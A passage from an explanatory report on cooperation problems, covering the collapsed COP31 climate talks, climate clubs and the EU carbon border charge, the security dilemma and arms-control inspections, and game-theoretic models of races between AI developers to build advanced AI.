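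Some observers blamed the EU for the collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, wrote that the EU had threatened to walk out unless the pact named the transition away from fossil fuels. They reported that many developing countries were willing to adopt the text despite its weakness on finance. They also disputed the figure of 130 supporters, since negotiating groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not back the EU's demand. Chatterjee and Kung wrote for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and relied partly on unnamed sources. But Dinakar also reported that India and China had accepted the pact despite reservations.

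Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then raised objections about trade (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). But the presidency had an interest in defending its handling of the talks, and the EU publicly objected that fossil fuels were missing.

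Kolson Hurley, Ainger and colleagues (2025) reported in *COP30 wrap* that governments there had also adopted a text that did not name fossil fuels, even though about 80 countries had wanted a plan for phasing them out. In Antalya the draft promoted carbon capture as well, and this time the EU and its allies refused to give way. Their refusal was the immediate cause of the collapse, but they were rejecting terms that Saudi Arabia and Russia had insisted on.

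### Losers at home

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that researchers had put too much weight on free riding. A carbon tax makes some people in a country poorer and others richer. Coal miners, oil companies and steelmakers may lose money, while companies that build wind turbines gain. Each side uses its votes, money and access to ministers to influence the government, whose policy reflects which side wins. If this is right, a country's climate policy would be much the same whatever other countries did.

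Aklin and Mildenberger used statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers to test whether governments base their climate efforts on those of others, and found little evidence that they do. Governments adopted climate policies whether or not others did, and whether or not a treaty existed to discourage free riding. For example, the Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States, and no other country left the Paris Agreement when Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017.

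They also argued that much of the evidence for free riding fits their own account equally well. A government that does little about emissions may be waiting for others to act, or it may be protecting its coal industry. An industry that expects to lose from a policy can complain about foreign free riders when its real objection is to the cost.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023) that this evidence does not refute the free-riding account, because free riders need not respond to what others do. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country acting alone loses 3.5 by cutting, however many others are cutting, so if one country stops, the rest have no new reason to stop. In versions of the model where each further cut does less good than the last, the others would cut slightly more to make up for it.

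A country that free rides may still cut some emissions. Olson's argument implies that it will make any cut that is worth more to it than it costs, for example because closing a coal plant also cleans the air in a nearby city. Evidence that governments act alone and take little notice of each other is therefore compatible with both accounts.

This reply makes the theory consistent with the test's result but does not show that free riding is the main obstacle. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence does count against the more hopeful idea that countries keep each other cutting emissions by threatening to stop if others do, because countries apparently did not carry out that threat after the American withdrawals. This weakens the case for treaties that depend on such threats.

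The two causes can also operate together. A government with no coal industry to protect would still tend to ignore how its emissions cuts benefit foreigners, and one that gave those benefits full weight might still lose a vote to coal miners. Penalties on countries outside a climate agreement would do most to reduce free riding, while compensation for miners would do most to reduce their opposition.

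### Which account fits Antalya

The accounts differ more clearly over what a country wants others to do. A free rider wants every other country to cut emissions, because it shares in the benefit. An oil exporter may want nobody to cut, because it loses sales when its customers use less oil. Suppose that, in the ten-country example, each cut abroad gives the exporter the usual benefit of 1 but costs it 3 in lost sales. The exporter would lose 2 on balance from each cut, so it would oppose a treaty even if the treaty required no cuts from it.

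Saudi Arabia acted more like this exporter than a free rider. The pact was not binding, so a free rider could have signed strong language, encouraged everyone else to follow it and done nothing itself. The Saudi delegation instead fought to keep fossil fuels out of a text addressed to all countries, and pressed for a technology that would let its customers keep burning oil. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Saudi energy minister told EU officials there was no evidence that fossil fuels caused climate change. That may have been a bargaining position, but a government hoping to benefit from other countries' cuts would have little reason to take it.

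This supports the claim that climate politics depends on who wins and who loses, although many of the losers in Antalya were whole countries rather than groups within them. The Saudi state owns most of the national oil company and depends on it for revenue, so the government and the industry that stands to lose have nearly the same interests. In a country with a more varied economy, the same conflict would be largely between its own industries and would take place before its delegation left for the talks.

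The quarrel over finance was also partly about who should bear a loss. Adaptation mainly protects the country that carries it out, so paying for a sea wall in another country does not contribute to a global public good as cutting emissions does. Developing countries asked for the money largely on grounds of fairness. Kenya's delegation said that countries that had emitted more in the past should take the lead in paying. But donors can also free ride, since each can hope that another will meet their shared obligation. The Adaptation Fund's large shortfall is consistent with that.

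What happened in Antalya does less to explain why countries that export little or no oil, gas or coal still pledge too little. They would gain from cuts made elsewhere, so free riding remains a plausible part of the explanation.

Great-power rivalry explains less of the outcome. The sharpest clash was between the EU and Saudi Arabia, which are not competing for military power. China was willing to accept the pact that the EU and the UK rejected. The United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement and sent no delegation. Trump has complained that the Paris Agreement treats China too leniently, which is partly a concern about relative gains. But his administration has also rolled back climate policies at home, so its objection goes well beyond China.

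Rivalry may still have had an indirect effect. Several negotiators told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had more bargaining power because the United States was not taking part and because Washington and Beijing were not working closely together to broker compromises, as they had at earlier summits. Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, said that the boundaries of the discussion had become less clear without one or two major players to define them. But governments reached agreement at COP30, even though the United States had also stayed away from that summit and China concentrated on its trade interests. Better relations between Washington and Beijing might have made a deal in Antalya more likely, but Saudi Arabia would still have had an interest in selling oil.

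### Climate clubs and the EU's carbon border charge

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a remedy for free riding in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club would all charge at least an agreed price for emitting carbon dioxide. They would also put the same percentage tariff on every import from countries outside the club, however cleanly the goods were made. The tariff is meant to make staying outside the club more expensive than joining.

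In the ten-country example, joining a group already making cuts costs a country 3.5 on net. Suppose each club member's tariff costs an outsider 0.6 and costs the member nothing. Five members would impose a penalty of 3, which is too small to attract a sixth. But if seven countries formed a club, each outsider would face a penalty of 4.2 and would do better to join. None of the seven would want to leave either, because the other six would impose a penalty of 3.6. The club would grow until it had all ten countries. Whether the same tariff works can therefore depend on how many countries start together.

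Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model of 15 countries and regions, using target carbon prices of $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no stable club achieved more than minimal cuts. At a target price of $25, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in every region. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions cost much more than paying the tariff. A modest tariff could therefore support a modest climate policy, but meeting the Paris goals may require a higher carbon price than such a tariff could support.

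The model treats each region as a single decision-maker that weighs its total costs and benefits. An industry hurt by the carbon price might block membership even if its country would gain overall. Nonmembers might also respond with their own tariffs. Nordhaus wanted governments to change international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would itself require wide agreement.

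The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the nearest existing policy, but it differs from a climate club in several ways.

| | Nordhaus's climate club | The EU's carbon border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | All imports from non-members | Cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity |
| Size of the charge | The same percentage on all goods | The EU's carbon price for the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad |
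| How to avoid it | The exporting country joins the club | The producer pollutes less or pays a carbon price at home |
| Main purpose | To make countries join | To stop production moving abroad to escape the EU's carbon price |

The charge has applied to imports since January 2026. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, importers will start buying certificates in February 2027 to cover goods imported in 2026. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it withdraws the free emission permits it gives its own producers in the same industries.

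The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because the revenue then stays at home. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly for this reason. The charge also addresses the conflict inside the EU, because a European steelmaker has less reason to fight a carbon price if its foreign competitors must pay one too.

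Many developing countries regard the charge as a trade barrier that makes them pay for a problem they did little to cause. Chatterjee and Kung reported that it was one of the trade measures these countries complained about in Antalya. A Venezuelan diplomat told Business Standard that climate ambition grows fastest when partners finance it, not when they "tax it at the ..." (*Energy security trumps climate action at COP31*).

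The charge also puts little pressure on the countries that most opposed naming fossil fuels, because it does not cover crude oil or natural gas. Nordhaus's tariff would cover both. But an oil exporter that expected the club to shrink its market would join only if staying out cost it more than the club's carbon price, and joining would help strengthen a group whose success would reduce its income.

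## Security rivalry: why rivals refuse deals that would help both

Military rivalry explained little of what happened in Antalya, partly because closing coal plants does not make a country easier to invade. Giving up weapons might, so rivals may refuse an arms agreement even if neither wants to free ride, because each fears what the other could do if the agreement failed.

### The security dilemma

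The political scientist Robert Jervis began *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the rabbit.

Suppose two states get 3 each if both disarm and 1 each if both arm. A state that arms alone gets 2, and a state that disarms alone gets 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by disarming if the other disarms too, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other. It should disarm if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If disarming alone exposed a state to conquest, so that it got −7 instead of 0, it would need to be about 89 per cent sure that the other would disarm. Cooperation would then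 be much harder, even though neither state would gain any more from arming alone.

Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was hard to invade and could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became dangerous. Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side, claimed a right to interfere in the politics of weaker states. Trust is also hard to sustain because leaders cannot bind their successors.

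Unlike hunters, states also face the security dilemma, in which one state's defences can threaten another. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. But the British navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

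The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. Suppose one side spends an extra $100 million on attacking forces, and each side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents of its own. The other side responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until the extra spending levels off at about $200 million in total. If each response instead has to be 20 per cent larger than the one before, spending keeps growing. An advantage for the attacker also makes crises more dangerous, because even a state that wants peace may strike first to avoid being struck.

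It also matters whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Forts protect a border but cannot occupy a neighbour's land, whereas heavy mobile guns can break through a neighbour's forts. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning when another state prepares to attack. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on its ability to retaliate. A shield over one side's cities would therefore threaten the other, because the shielded side could attack with less fear of retaliation.

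Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell attack from defence** | Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this, as its leaders saw it. | States still alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe. Most of history resembles this. |
| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed. An example would be nuclear missiles on submarines that enemies could find. | States can protect themselves without threatening others. An example would be nuclear missiles on submarines that enemies could not find. |

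Leaders act on their beliefs about these variables, and those beliefs may be wrong. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced Europeans that attack had the advantage, but in 1914 trenches and machine guns gave it to the defence. It can also be unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. Anti-aircraft weapons look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

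In its pure form, the security dilemma involves states that would be content with what they have. Reassurance would do little to dissuade a government that wants to conquer its neighbour. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, criticised arms control advocates for assuming that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals.

### Relative gains

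In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) used the idea of relative gains to argue that Keohane and others were too hopeful about international institutions. Grieco held that states mainly want to prevent others from gaining relative power, so they will give up even large gains if a partner would gain more.

Suppose a deal would give A 6 and its rival B 10. Each side values the deal at its own gain minus *k* times the other's gain, where *k* measures how much it minds the other gaining. The deal is worth 6 − 10*k* to A, which refuses it if *k* exceeds 0.6. If each side gained 8, the deal would be worth 8 − 8*k* to each, and both would accept it for any *k* below 1. The total gain is 16 in both cases, so B could get A to accept the original deal by giving A 2 of its 10. But if *k* is 1, no division can make both sides better off, because any improvement for one is an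 equal loss for the other.

This formula comes from Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Grieco subtracted *k* times the gap between the two gains, so in his version, A would refuse only if *k* exceeded 1.5. In both versions, concern about relative gains can make it harder to agree on how to divide the benefits, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a deal.

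Concern for relative gains can also slow bargaining. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, simulated two governments that negotiate repeatedly. When they cared only about their own gains, they came very close to the best available outcome within seven rounds. When *k*, the weight they put on relative gains, was 0.9, they needed about 50 rounds to come nearly as close, and had little incentive to continue in any one round. When *k* was 1, they made no progress.

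A large shared danger makes the gap between the gains matter less. If the deal above also spared each side a loss of 90 from a disaster, the gains would be 96 and 100, and A would refuse only if *k* exceeded 0.96. Lieshout (1992) made a similar objection to Grieco in *Neo-institutional realism*, arguing that a state facing destruction by an enemy will join an ally even if the ally benefits far more. But a shared danger has this effect only if both sides believe that it is real and that the deal would reduce it.

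The value of *k* also needs explaining. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that concern about relative gains results from a state's security environment, including the security dilemma. A rival's gain matters more if the rival can use it to attack. *k* should therefore be high when attack has the advantage and low when states can easily defend themselves.

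Snidal's main reply to Grieco was that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose A compares itself with the average of its rivals. If B is its only rival, the rivals' average gain is 10. If A has four rivals and only B benefits from the deal, the average is 2.5. The deal is then worth 6 − 2.5*k* to A, so A would accept it even if *k* were 2. A state that refuses such deals may also fall behind others that make them.

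In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on those assumptions. The averaging example, however, assumes that A cares equally about all its rivals. If A fears only B, adding three harmless states changes nothing. Snidal agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and may matter when a few states dominate. The problem should therefore be more serious in a military contest between the United States and China than in climate talks among nearly 200 governments.

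### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, pointed out that a state can prove it is complying with an arms agreement by letting inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. Fear of secret cheating therefore does not seem to fully explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, because it leaves open why states so often refuse that access.

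A deal needs more inspection when the temptation to cheat is greater. Suppose a state receives benefits worth 20 for complying. Secretly trying to build a weapon costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 50 more than getting caught. Cheating therefore has an expected gain of 9, before counting any lost benefits. The state loses its benefits if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds and reveals the weapon. To deter the state, inspectors must have at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles to 40 per cent, they need a 92 per cent chance. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore require much closer inspection.

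Inspectors may also learn things that would help an enemy attack. Suppose the rival needs a 92 per cent chance of detecting cheating, which requires access to secret bases, but the state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman called this the trade-off between transparency and security. It disappears if the rival can see enough from outside, for example by satellite, and it is mild if there are few other secrets near the weapons.

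The great powers faced this problem between the world wars. They limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military use and only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

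Iraq resisted inspections in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear for his safety, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

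Careful design can reduce the problem. In talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one factory, a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the details of others. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book also stresses that domestic political uncertainty, caused by a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. This would fit the INF talks, which failed in 1983 and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

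Coe and Vaynman found that the trade-off arose in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. A government that does not want a deal can also use spying as an excuse, so its complaints about inspections do not prove that better inspections would have changed its mind.

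### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and would search for secret work in every country. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs before agreeing on controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented it from going further.

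The trade-off between transparency and security was a serious obstacle to a deal. The United States needed inspectors inside the Soviet Union because it could not detect a secret bomb programme from outside. But the inspectors would also have learned where important Soviet industries were while the United States still had bombs to use against them. American officials had similar worries about inspections of their own country. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report which found that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets.

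The order of the steps added a relative-gains problem. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, but the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory and delayed its own programme. Even if the plan had succeeded, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have built one.

The historian David Holloway doubted that a better offer would have worked, because Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build one. Another historian, Barton Bernstein, held both governments responsible, since neither would take the risks the other required. If Holloway is right, the details of inspection mattered less, but the security dilemma could still help explain Stalin's decision, because he gave the order two weeks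 after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

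This deception was possible because defensive work is hard to distinguish from offensive work. The convention allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, but scientists may grow a dangerous germ either to test a vaccine or to make a weapon, using much of the same equipment. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

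Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a ban on weapons this easy to hide should fail without inspections, and the Soviet Union did violate it. The theory explains less well why the United States agreed to the ban. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His administration therefore expected the United States to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated or, in Jervis's terms, exploited it.

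Historians disagree about how far fear drove the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no sign of one. His account fits a security dilemma, but histories of the programme also emphasise the ambitions of Soviet scientists. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership that molecular biology had military uses, which brought money to a field that had suffered badly under Stalin. If such ambitions were the main cause, reassurance from Washington might have changed little.

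The trade-off between verification and secrecy became clearer after the Cold War. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's biological facilities. They visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the process stalled in the mid-1990s. Russia may have been protecting legitimate military secrets or hiding further violations, and outsiders could not tell which. The United States worried about exposing its own secrets when it rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

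### The end of New START

Rivals sometimes accept inspections. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the Biden administration agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years without conditions, although some experts wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons it did not cover. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

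Vladimir Putin's stated reason fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites. Ukrainian drones struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, but Russia had already refused inspections that August, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions hindered its own inspectors. The timing suggests that the attacks were not the original cause. Another explanation is issue linkage, in which Russia used the treaty to pressure the United States over Ukraine.

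After inspections ended, Russia promised to keep observing the limits, and American satellites could still count missile silos, submarines and bombers, though not the warheads inside a missile. But the treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. He had long wanted China to join one, but China had refused, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller.

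Concern about relative gains helps explain the American position. A limit that kept the United States level with Russia would also stop it from building more weapons while China caught up. China made a deal between the other two countries harder because it would benefit without accepting any limits. Snidal, by contrast, expected additional states to make relative gains less important.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* offers a simpler explanation: solving inspection problems does not help until both sides are seriously open to a deal, and they did not seem to be. Putin's offer suggests that Russia was somewhat open to one, although the offer would have required little of it. The offer involved no inspections, so the United States could have accepted it without exposing any secrets. The trade-off between transparency and security may have helped end inspections,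 but it does not explain why the limits lapsed.

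## Races to build advanced AI: when competitors cut safety and when they hold back

Developers of advanced AI compete to be the first to build something new, whereas arms control treaties limit weapons that states already know how to build. A developer may be able to go faster by taking fewer precautions, but if it builds a system that nobody can control, its rivals will suffer too. Economists and philosophers have used formal models to work out when this competition leads rivals to cut safety and when they would hold back in their own interest.

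### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

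A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the winner if another team's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it nearly a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. To remove this incentive, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which makes disaster 70 per cent likely. If enmity were only 0.5, the leader could keep its safety level at 0.6.

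The table gives the chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety.

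Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

### Racing and pacing

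The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any time change how fast they advance their capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, called the safety threshold, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. If either firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Otherwise, there is no risk.

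A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They are "pacing" when they advance along the threshold at speed *g*.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.4, *g* is 0.5 and time is in years. Two firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at 0.5 − 0.4, or 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they advance at half the speed and their profits grow at 5 per cent a year, but they avoid the risk.

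To compare the two, suppose that the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever a firm is above the threshold, and that firms discount future profits at rate *r*. A stream of profits that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times its current level. A constant risk of losing the stream has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

- Joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).
- Joint racing is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

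Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *r* − *g*(α − β) is no larger than *r* + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels out, which leaves:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a risk of at least 5 per cent a year, which equals the growth in profits they give up by pacing.

This is also the lower of the paper's two cutoffs, and joint pacing can be an equilibrium above it. But firms that would both gain from pacing may still race. Suppose a firm that is slightly ahead expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slowed to the threshold speed, it would then lose (1 − *g*)α, or 25 per cent a year, in growth, so it would slow down only if the risk were above 25 per cent.

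| Risk per year above the threshold | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can both firms pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 25% | No | Yes |

The middle range resembles Jervis's stag hunt. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to hold back, and races if it expects the other to race. When the firms are level, pausing alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the risk depends on whichever firm is further ahead. A company can therefore sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while refusing to slow down alone.

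Competition for each other's customers reduces the lower cutoff. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.4, that cutoff would be 20 per cent instead of 5. If firms mostly take business from each other, neither gains much when both race, so both give up less by pacing. But β does not affect the upper cutoff, so the race can persist at the same levels of risk.

Firms can also wait too long to hold back. If they are already above the threshold, they would have to pause until safety catches up, and would remain exposed to disaster while they wait. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent a year and firms discount future profits at 20 per cent, two firms that are level would prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up within about 2.3 years.

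When the risk grows as firms move further above the threshold, the same two cutoffs apply to an average-like measure that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Greater patience also helps, because the worst risks of a race come later.

Unlike AI developers, the firms in the model know exactly where the threshold is. Uncertainty about a threshold led every group to fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need more capable AI systems to learn how to control them, slowing down would improve safety less than the model implies. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

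Even then, the most profitable arrangement for firms may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can respond to each other's past conduct, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example, with a risk of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 20 per cent, meets their condition for this.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies can use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm can therefore build a lead before its rival has any reason to respond.

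In the same example, with a risk of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 20 per cent, one firm might start racing secretly while the other paces. Once its extra capability reaches the market, its profits grow at 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 30 per cent a year, until the rival's response reaches the market. That growth exactly offsets the discount rate and the risk, so each year of this advantage is worth one year of current profits. The race that follows is worth another 5 years of profits, while pacing would have been worth 6.67. Cheating therefore pays if the advantage lasts longer than 1.67 years, or 20 months. If the risk is only 6 per cent, about four months is enough. If the risk is above 25 per cent, firms can sustain pacing however long the advantage would last.

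Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model learn how close a rival is but cannot respond to what it does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and that threat discourages cheating.

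In this version, the firms threaten to race forever once cheating is discovered. This threat has the weakness that Barrett found in climate treaties, because both firms might prefer to forgive the cheating and go back to pacing. When progress is visible, the firms do not need such a threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then both can pace again.

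The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Transparency would be harder to arrange between the two countries. Two American companies can admit the same evaluators, but foreign inspectors in an AI laboratory might learn military secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described.

### The case for racing

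*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as the most competent people. The case assumes that developers could build AGI soon and that it would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gains that power, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

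The best argument for racing is that a hostile state might win. If China would build AGI whatever the United States did, American restraint would leave the danger of losing control of AGI in place and make it more likely that an authoritarian government gained the power to dominate other countries, perhaps permanently. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But the United States may never gain a comfortable lead if its rival responds by racing harder.

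One can accept this argument without thinking that racing is safe. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues did not model enmity above 1, at which a government would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

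Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that make the race a prisoner's dilemma, then revise them in two steps. The table shows what a state gets in each case.

| | The case for racing | Counting the dangers of a race | Also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

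They lower the payoff from a mutual race because hurrying would leave less time for safety research and for governments to adapt, and because a country might start a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. Solving the technical problem of control would not remove the danger of war. They lower the payoff from racing alone because a small lead might not bring dominance, particularly if rivals can steal the leading models.

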